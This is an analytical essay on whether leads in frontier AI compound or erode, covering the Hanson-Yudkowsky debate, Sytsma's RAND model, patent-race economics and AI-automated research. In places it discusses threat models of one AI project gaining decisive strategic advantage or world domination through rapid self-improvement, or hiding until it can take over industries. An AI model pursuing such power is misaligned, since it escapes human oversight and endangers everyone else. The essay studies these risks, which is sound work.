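# Do Leads in AI Compound or Erode? How Long Command of Frontier AI Can Stay Concentrated

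## What a lead in AI is, and two expectations about it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a lead is the advantage that the developer of the most capable models has over all others. The developer may be a company or a country, counting all the country's companies together. The frontier is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date. The public frontier is the set of most capable models that companies have released, which can differ because companies keep some models to themselves for a while. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and a developer behind it is a follower. Some people who study the subject expect a lead to help the leader get further ahead, and others expect it to shrink, as earlier technological leads did.

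A frontier model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model captures patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. "Compute" is the computing power used to train, refine and run the model. Besides compute and data, a developer needs skilled people and good algorithms, the methods that determine how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute. By the start of 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

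A rival can get some of these ingredients more easily than others. Methods spread more easily than chips, because anyone who learns a method can use it without taking it from its owner. Access to a finished model depends on its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall the model once people have copied it, so each release raises the level from which every follower starts.

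### Lag and capability gap

There are two ways to say how far behind a follower is. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between them on the same day. If the leader's ability rises at a steady pace, the two are tied together:

capability gap = pace of progress × lag

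Suppose the frontier rises by 12 points a year on some scale and a follower trails by six months, so the gap is 6 points. If progress speeds up to 24 points a year and the follower still trails by six months, the gap grows to 12 points. The gap can grow even if the lag shrinks. At the faster pace, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points, which is still wider than the original 6. The claims that followers are catching up and that the leader is pulling away can therefore both be right.

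The research organisation Epoch AI publishes figures for both the lag and the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score, which is 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025). In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by four months on average, and by 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. These figures fit the formula badly. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so at that pace a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 4 points. But the formula assumes steady progress, and real models arrive in jumps. The scores are also uncertain (the range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166), so for both reasons a lag and a gap measured over a few months can easily disagree by this much.

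The lag also varies by capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Why a lead might compound

The oldest version of the argument comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

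That passage is about machines outrunning people. It takes a further premise to get from there to one developer outrunning the others, namely that the gains stay with whoever makes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, argued for this premise in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected as a book. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast.)

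Yudkowsky's case has two parts, and the first concerns speed. Natural selection produced brains, but brains did not redesign natural selection. People then produced science and industry, but with the same brains as the first farmers. In each period the inventor stayed almost fixed while its inventions accumulated. An AI able to rewrite its own program would not stay fixed, because it could use its output to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared the change to going from collecting a bond's regular payments to reinvesting them. Such a system makes little progress until its ability passes some threshold, after which it improves very rapidly.

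The second part, about location, matters more for the question of leads. Yudkowsky observed that the AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs, so it was easier for a program to relearn everything from raw data than to buy another program's learned concepts and use them. Improvements to code would face the same barrier, because an AI could modify its own program far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI built differently. Improvements, and the "compound interest" on them, would therefore stay local. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take weeks, but thought the argument would still hold if it took two years. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) again treated local and distributed explosions as separate possibilities.

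In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI takes days or weeks to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project will get there alone. That project could then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. On this view, an ordinary lag between technological rivals would be enough to make this possible.

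Later writers have argued that a lead could compound without any machine rewriting itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two feedback loops that could have this effect. Wide use of AI yields experience that improves the models, and income from AI pays for more computing hardware, which allows wider use.

### Why a lead might erode

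Hanson did not deny that tools can improve tools. In the first post of the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools good at improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of years on one of the most general technologies of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and other people built the industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

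Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far ahead the best competitor gets. The lead grows when earlier wins help bring later ones, and when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, because rivals copy what works, and shared standards make leaked information more useful to whoever receives it. If firms buy inputs from each other, a winner's gains also reach its suppliers. Hanson thinks farming and industry left much less inequality among competitors than the earliest transitions in the history of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

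Hanson was not persuaded by feedback loops alone, because economies are full of them. For example, cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which in turn helps to improve transport. Such loops speed up growth, but the growth usually spreads. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that AI could help to improve AI, but disagreed about whether one project could keep the benefit to itself.

Events since 2008 have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand and share it among AI systems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, clearly favors Yudkowsky on this point, since modern systems learn from data and don't need Cyc. Hanson did better on incompatible designs. He predicted that AI, like steam cars and early computers, would begin in many forms and settle on a common one, and most leading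 models now use variants of one design, the transformer. An improvement found in one laboratory often works in another, if the other hears of it, so a leader now has to rely more on secrecy than on incompatibility. Hanson still thinks secrecy is a weak support. He wrote in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that powerful technologies are rarely kept secret for long within one project.

Economists who study diffusion, the spread of technologies between firms and countries, arrived at a similar expectation by another route. Sytsma cites Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum (1996) and Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) as examples. They expect followers to catch up by investing, imitating and moving resources to wherever the new technology pays. In the strongest form of this view, as Sytsma puts it, convergence is certain in the long run and only its speed is in doubt. A shorter essay with the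 same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points to Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. Both eroded, Britain's despite active efforts to keep it.

These precedents are good evidence that a lead in AI will eventually end, but weaker evidence that it will be short, since machinery took decades to spread. They also come from technologies that did not take over the work of inventing their own successors, whereas Good and Yudkowsky expected AI to do so.

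### Who stays ahead, and of whom

Arguments about leads in AI often treat three questions as one: whether the same organisation stays ahead, whether the leading group stays small, and whether one country stays ahead. The evidence so far supports different answers to them.

No organisation held first place for long in Epoch AI's scores from August 2025 to April 2026. OpenAI began the period in first place with GPT-5. Google passed it in November with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI narrowly retook the lead in December with GPT-5.2, Google regained it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI took it again in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these margins are too small to trust, because the order can change between versions of the index. On an earlier set of Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of GPT-5.2.

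The group near the top was still small. In late April 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models within about 4 points of the highest score. A close race and a small leading group can go together because, according to Hanson's list of conditions, adding competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best but widens the gap between the best and the average. Firms can overtake one another every few months while most would-be developers fall further behind all of them.

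Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. An idea that passes from one Californian company to another erodes only the first company's lead, while one that passes to a laboratory in Beijing also erodes the American lead.

A company that expects to be overtaken within months has little chance of dictating terms to anyone, but four companies that expect to stay ahead of all others might be able to do so if they acted together or if one government controlled them all.

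### What makes a lead durable

A lead is durable, in the sense that matters for power, if it lasts long enough for the holder to turn it into power that remains after the lead is gone. For example, if UberTool's plan worked, rivals who copied its tools a year later would end its technical lead, but the company would already own most industries and would keep them.

How long a lead needs to last depends on what the leader is trying to do and on how quickly others notice and respond. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky treated two years as long or short in itself when they touched on this near the end of their debate. Hanson remarked that if an AI took two years to become overwhelmingly powerful and was visible after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

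A leader keeps some advantages even after a follower matches its model. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes convergence in capability from convergence in economic results, using the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, but the efficiency gains behind it did not give China as many data centres as the United States, or put AI to work in as many Chinese firms.

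## When a gap grows and when it shrinks

A single equation can describe both compounding and erosion. Suppose the gap between leader and follower changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

change in gap per year = k × gap

After n years the gap is then e^(kn) times its starting size, where e is about 2.718. If k is positive, the gap compounds and doubles every 0.69/k years. If k is negative, the gap erodes and halves every 0.69/|k| years. For example, the gap doubles in about five years if k is 0.14 and halves in the same time if k is −0.14. The size of the lead doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, so even a huge lead eventually disappears if k is negative.

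Some advantages add a fixed amount to the gap each year, however wide it already is. For example, one country may train more engineers than the other. If that adds 0.07 a year while k is −0.14, the gap settles at 0.07/0.14 = 0.5. So a lead that lasts for years isn't proof of compounding.

Economists usually measure the productivity gap between a leader and a follower as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their productivity levels. If the leader is twice as productive as the follower, the gap is 0.69. If it is 100 times as productive, the gap is 4.6. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a leader that was 1.5 times as productive becomes 2.25 times as productive. If the leading country grows faster than the follower and both growth rates are constant, the gap widens by the same amount each year. The lead compounds only if the leader's growth advantage also increases as the gap widens.

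### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma's 2026 model for RAND follows two economies, or blocs of countries, once AI can do any work that people can do. It tracks three linked gaps between them, all in logarithms. T is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI labour is. D is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy uses. H is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to run AI. Together they determine Y, the gap in income per person.

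change in T = t × T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

change in D = d × D + ρ × T − τ × (D − H, when D exceeds H)

change in H = h × H + μ × Y

t, d and h are the equivalents of k for each gap taken alone. Each is negative if its gap closes by itself, as when knowledge spreads to the follower (t), the leader's market fills up (d) or the follower builds its own data centres (h). The Greek letters link the gaps. Running AI at scale teaches its developers how to improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, τ lowers deployment towards what the hardware can run. Sytsma also gives the leader a temporary boost in all three equations, which lasts between three months and two years before fading.

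Income depends on these gaps and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, which has a weight of 0.3. If investors respond quickly, capital moves in step with productivity and Y equals T + D. If they respond slowly, capital closes 7 to 12 percent of the remaining distance each year. Sytsma therefore distinguishes four cases, by whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. An economy can move from plentiful to scarce hardware as its deployment grows.

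### The two thresholds

With plentiful hardware, T and D form a closed loop. If both gaps would close by themselves, the loop makes them grow when

β × ρ > t × d

In words, the development flywheel (Sytsma's term for learning from use combined with wider use of better AI) must be stronger than the spread of knowledge and market saturation. If t is positive, a technology lead widens on its own, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The right-hand side is then negative, because d is always negative in the model, so the gap grows however weak the flywheel is.

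With scarce hardware, deployment can't run ahead of H, and the loop goes through income instead. The condition becomes

β × μ > t × (h + μ)

Here the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, and improves the technology through experience with that AI. The gap grows if this happens faster than the follower can learn the technology and build its own hardware. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader is the one who can afford to relieve it.

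The appendix to Sytsma's report derives both conditions correctly. For slow capital with scarce hardware, it gives a longer list of requirements instead of a simple threshold, and one coefficient lacks a term (0.3 × t × h). Neither complication matters much, because the last coefficient on the list contains the same inequality as the fast-capital case. When t is negative, the other requirements follow from that inequality for every value Sytsma considers. Slow capital delays the growth of an income gap but doesn't prevent it.

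A numerical example shows how far crossing a threshold is from dominating a rival. It assumes that t is −0.15 and d is −0.20, so t × d is 0.03, and that hardware is plentiful. The table shows how fast the gaps grow or shrink once the ratio between them is steady.

| β × ρ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | halves in 4.6 years |
| 0.02 | halves in 22 years |
| 0.03 | stays constant |
| 0.04 | doubles in 26 years |
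| 0.25 | doubles in 2.1 years |

The values 0.02 and 0.04 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but a government with ten years of data could hardly tell them apart. At 0.04, a leader that starts with 1.65 times the follower's income would take about 84 years to become 100 times as rich as the follower. If technology's feedback on itself were the only force, with t = 0.5, the gap would double every 1.4 years and the leader would reach that ratio in under five years.

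Scarce hardware slows the process. With t = −0.15, h = −0.20 and a strong learning effect (β = 0.5), the gap grows if μ is above 0.046. At μ = 0.1, the highest value simulated, the gap doubles about every seven years.

Sytsma defines decisive economic advantage as a regime in which feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore balance "on relevant strategic timescales". But the mathematical test is only whether some combination of the gaps grows, however slowly. A gap that doubles in 26 years passes, even though the follower has decades to change its policies.

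### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random, with every value in a range equally likely, and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time.

| Coefficient | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| t, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | ageing of research knowledge; AI that speeds up research |
| d, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | spread of smartphones |
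| h, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | no precedent |
| ρ, technology to deployment | 0 to 1 | no precedent |
| τ, hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | no precedent |

The temporary pushes range from 0 to 1 a year. At 1 a year, a two-year head start leaves the leader about seven times ahead before any feedback acts.

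The gap shrank towards zero in 21 percent of the runs and grew in the other 79 percent. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within the 20 years. That share ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap grew, as expected from the equations. In the 28 percent of runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years.

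Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive t. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the rest and the development flywheel for two. Sytsma's leader took a median of about 10 years to reach that gap in runs with a positive t, though a few took only three, and about 14.5 years in the other runs.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, and the headline result mostly reflects the choice to let t go as high as 0.50. Since t can lie between −0.30 and 0.50, five-eighths of the draws are positive, and a positive t always makes the gap grow. Nearly half of the remaining draws meet the hardware condition. The ranges alone therefore imply that about 80 percent of runs diverge, matching the computed result.

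Separating the runs by the sign of t is more informative than pooling them. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive t, and 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative t, about 5 percent did. So if AI doesn't make technology leads self-reinforcing, extreme dominance is possible but uncommon in the model. Sytsma's robustness checks vary such things as capital's share of income and the 100-fold cutoff, but not the range of t, so they don't address this dependence on t.

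The flywheel is rare in the simulations because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma attributes the rarity to the narrow conditions that a flywheel requires, but about 86 percent of the draws with a negative t satisfy β × ρ > t × d. Most do because the midpoints of the ranges for β and ρ give a product of 0.25, many times a typical threshold. If hardware were plentiful for longer, the flywheel would be much more common.

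### Where the figure of 0.5 comes from

Much depends on the upper limit for t, which Sytsma derives from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, or grows by 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If AI takes over AI research, progress might be four times as fast, a figure within the range that Eth and Davidson (2025) consider. The leader would then gain an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for the economy's technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after others have copied what they can. The result is 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

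This calculation gives the amount by which the leader pulls ahead each year, but in the equation t multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller leads, the equation understates the effect Sytsma estimated, and for larger leads it increasingly overstates it. Even if the gap grew by a constant 0.5 a year, the leader would have a 100-fold technology lead in about nine years. But the estimate doesn't show whether a growing lead also speeds up the leader's research.

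### How much depends on the other assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without diminishing returns. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. Extra AI adds less to income while people still do most of the work, but this effect fades as AI becomes the larger part of the workforce.

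That conclusion holds only if AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do. With an elasticity of 2, a further 1 percent of AI labour raises total effective labour by 0.75 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it raises the total by only 0.1 percent, and the gain keeps shrinking as more AI is added, because the work that only people can do limits the total. In that case, deployment could never produce an unlimited income gap, although a lead in technology still could.

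The equations are also linear, with coefficients that stay the same however wide the gap becomes. At t = 0.5, a leader whose technology is 100 times as good as the follower's would multiply its advantage by about 20 in the following year, and by far more in the year after. No economy behaves like this for long. Sytsma notes that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap settles at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. That may be little comfort to the follower, but it matters for judging whether a lead is permanent.

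The model has only two blocs, with no allies or third countries, and doesn't explicitly include trade between them. If the leader sells AI services abroad, the follower gains some of the benefit, though it may also have less reason to develop its own. The model also leaves out rivalry among companies inside a bloc, and it tracks income, which Sytsma distinguishes from military and political power. Apart from some separate tests of policy, neither side reacts to the other, so the follower keeps investing the same share of its income even as the gap widens.

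### Who tries harder

Economists who study innovation races have focused on this reaction. In their models, firms choose how much to spend on research, and a lead grows if the leader has more reason to spend than its rivals.

The classic disagreement is about whether an established monopolist will also win the next invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) treated a patent race as an auction, which the firm that spends most is certain to win. Suppose the incumbent's monopoly is worth 100. If a challenger wins the patent, the two firms compete, leaving the incumbent with 30 and the challenger with 40. The challenger will pay at most 40 for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to 70 to avoid falling from 100 to 30. The incumbent therefore wins, as it would whenever competition reduces total profit.

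Jennifer Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite result for inventions that make the old product worthless, using a model in which spending raises the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Both firms compete for the same prize, since whoever wins takes the whole market. But the incumbent earns money from its old product until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. The challenger has no such income and spends more. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives a short proof and points out that the two models differ in timing as well as uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery's auction works as if one firm committed first, whereas in Reinganum's model both choose at once. With simultaneous choices, the challenger can be more likely to win even when there is no uncertainty.

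Small improvements favour the incumbent and revolutionary ones favour the challenger, at least if no firm can commit to its spending in advance. Gilbert's survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) adds that an incumbent facing uncertainty may invest more than twice as much as an entrant when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that an incumbent that can commit to its spending has more incentive to invest than any outsider, as long as anyone can enter the race.

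A leader can invest more than any single rival and still usually lose. In Gilbert's example, an incumbent that invests twice as much as each of eight challengers has only a 20 percent chance of making the next discovery. First place among AI companies could therefore keep changing hands, as it did from August 2025 to April 2026, even if the leader always invested the most.

Firms seldom compete in only one race, so later models follow a long series of races. In Vickers's model, two firms compete for one cost-saving patent after another, and each winner moves ahead of its rival. If the firms' combined profits are higher when their costs are close together, the laggard wins every time and the lead alternates. Very intense price competition can instead help one firm become dominant over time, because a firm with slightly higher costs then earns almost nothing and the leader has a lot to protect.

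Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, generalise the point: the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' joint payoff. Suppose the leader earns 90 and the laggard 5 if the gap widens, and they earn 50 and 40 if it narrows. The leader has 40 at stake and the laggard 35, so the leader tries harder. The leader's stake is larger because the firms' combined earnings are higher with a wide gap (95) than with a narrow one (90). The cost of effort also counts, and since firms often spend most when they are level, a wide gap can save both firms money. But Budd and colleagues also found cases where the laggard works harder although every other influence favours the leader. Patterns of effort and leadership can sustain each other, so the same market may develop in more than one way.

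How a gap changes also depends on whether a laggard can jump straight to the front. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) assumes that it can't and must first draw level with the leader. In its model, imitation closes the gap, but both firms then have a strong reason to innovate and open a new one, because a step ahead lets them escape from competition. The paper finds that a little imitation therefore speeds up progress in the whole industry, as it brings firms level more often, but that too much slows it down.

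A firm's past research can widen or narrow a gap. If it counts towards success and luck plays no part, a firm that is far enough ahead is sure to win, and its rivals have no reason to keep competing. If luck does play a part, the leader may instead invest less and rely on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) that Gilbert describes, the follower always invests more than the leader if additional experience brings diminishing returns. If experience brings increasing returns, the follower outspends the leader only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own. The gap could then shrink for firms near the frontier and grow for those far behind it, which a model with one constant k cannot reproduce.

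All of these results depend on what the winner gets. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent is safe because one patent controls the only way into the market. Vickers shows that the incumbent's position is much weaker when any one of several patents would let a rival in, since it has to win them all. AI companies are closer to Vickers's case, because they protect their methods mainly by secrecy and a rival can often reach a similar capability by another route. A leader in AI can't count on buying up all of these routes, so if its lead compounds, the cause is more likely to be faster research, greater income or better data.

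## Compounding through AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in AI can compound most directly through research on AI itself. The leading company uses its best model to help build the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and looks for bugs, so the company's researchers get more done. The next model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its successor. If this loop speeds up progress dramatically without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from compute, including algorithms and training data.

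Computer chips have helped to design better chips for decades without triggering an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI differs because it could take over nearly all of the work. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all this capacity for research.

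### What decides whether progress accelerates

A better model adds research labour, which speeds up progress. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier discoveries, which slows progress down. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine the two effects in an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

growth rate of S = constant × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ ÷ S^β

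S is the quality of the software, which doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and is unrelated to the β in Sytsma's model.

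Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. Davidson and Houlden keep C fixed, because they want to know what software can do by itself. The equation then becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ − β)

Progress accelerates if αλ is larger than β. The ratio between them is r, the returns to software research:

r = αλ / β

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2. With these values, doubling the software doubles the AI labour, which raises the pace by 23 percent, but the next discoveries are harder, so the pace ends up only 3.5 percent higher.

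### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r from history, because it equals the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Epoch AI found a value of about 1.4 for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Davidson and Houlden start from this figure and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

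Several of these adjustments are guesses, and r is close enough to 1 that any of the large ones could determine whether it ends up above or below 1. For example, r would be about 0.6 without the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson also conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

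Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent range includes values below 1. All the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

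The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but is a poor guide to how fast. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures gives an r of about 1.4, not far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Yet each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by 31 percent in the first case and 3.5 percent in the second. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the 31 percent rate, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. The acceleration differs so much mainly because Chan and colleagues' calculation ignores limits on compute, while Davidson and Houlden give labour only half the weight in research and assume more duplicated effort.

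In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, most of the speed-up comes instead from the initial jump when AI takes over AI research. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that this would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, with an average of about 5.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
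| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more labour on the pace, αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Software can't improve forever, so in the simulations r falls steadily towards zero as software nears its limit. With every parameter set to its middle value, r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings. By then feedback has raised the pace by only about a sixth beyond the initial eightfold jump.

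In about 60 percent of all the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year, and in about 20 percent it makes at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower when AI takes over the leader's research, and the leader then progresses four times as fast. The follower keeps its old pace until it reaches the level at which the leader automated, then automates too. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, starting from the follower's level when the leader automated.

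| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 6 months |
| 6 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6 months |
| 12 | 54 | 30 | 24 | 6 months |

In the six months before the follower automates, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 24 months. The capability gap quadruples, but the lag doesn't change, because the follower makes the same progress six months later. If r is above 1 and the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing while the lag stays at six months. The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage, for example because it has fewer chips.

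The wider gap would also be temporary. If software has room for 11 years of progress at the old pace, and progress stays four times as fast, the leader reaches the limit after 33 months and the follower after 39. The gap would stay at 24 months of progress for over two years and then close within six months.

A shorter lag could still produce a large gap if progress accelerated enough. If a follower is always four months behind on the same path, the largest gap equals the progress the leader makes in its fastest four months. In about 40 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, that is at least three years of progress at the recent pace, and in about 10 percent it is at least ten years.

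### How much AI speeds up research so far

In early 2025, however, AI slowed developers down in a randomised trial by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI. The trial involved 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports, but believed it had made them faster. A later METR trial with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

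OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every day of human work in the company's research organisation in mid-August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure had reached 5.7 by November, and cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still set the overall direction at both companies, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

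These figures measure activity, which may grow much faster than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, each researcher got more than twice as much done. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised one such survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

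To measure the pace of progress from inside a company, METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

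METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

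Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that some of what makes it faster would also speed up its rivals.

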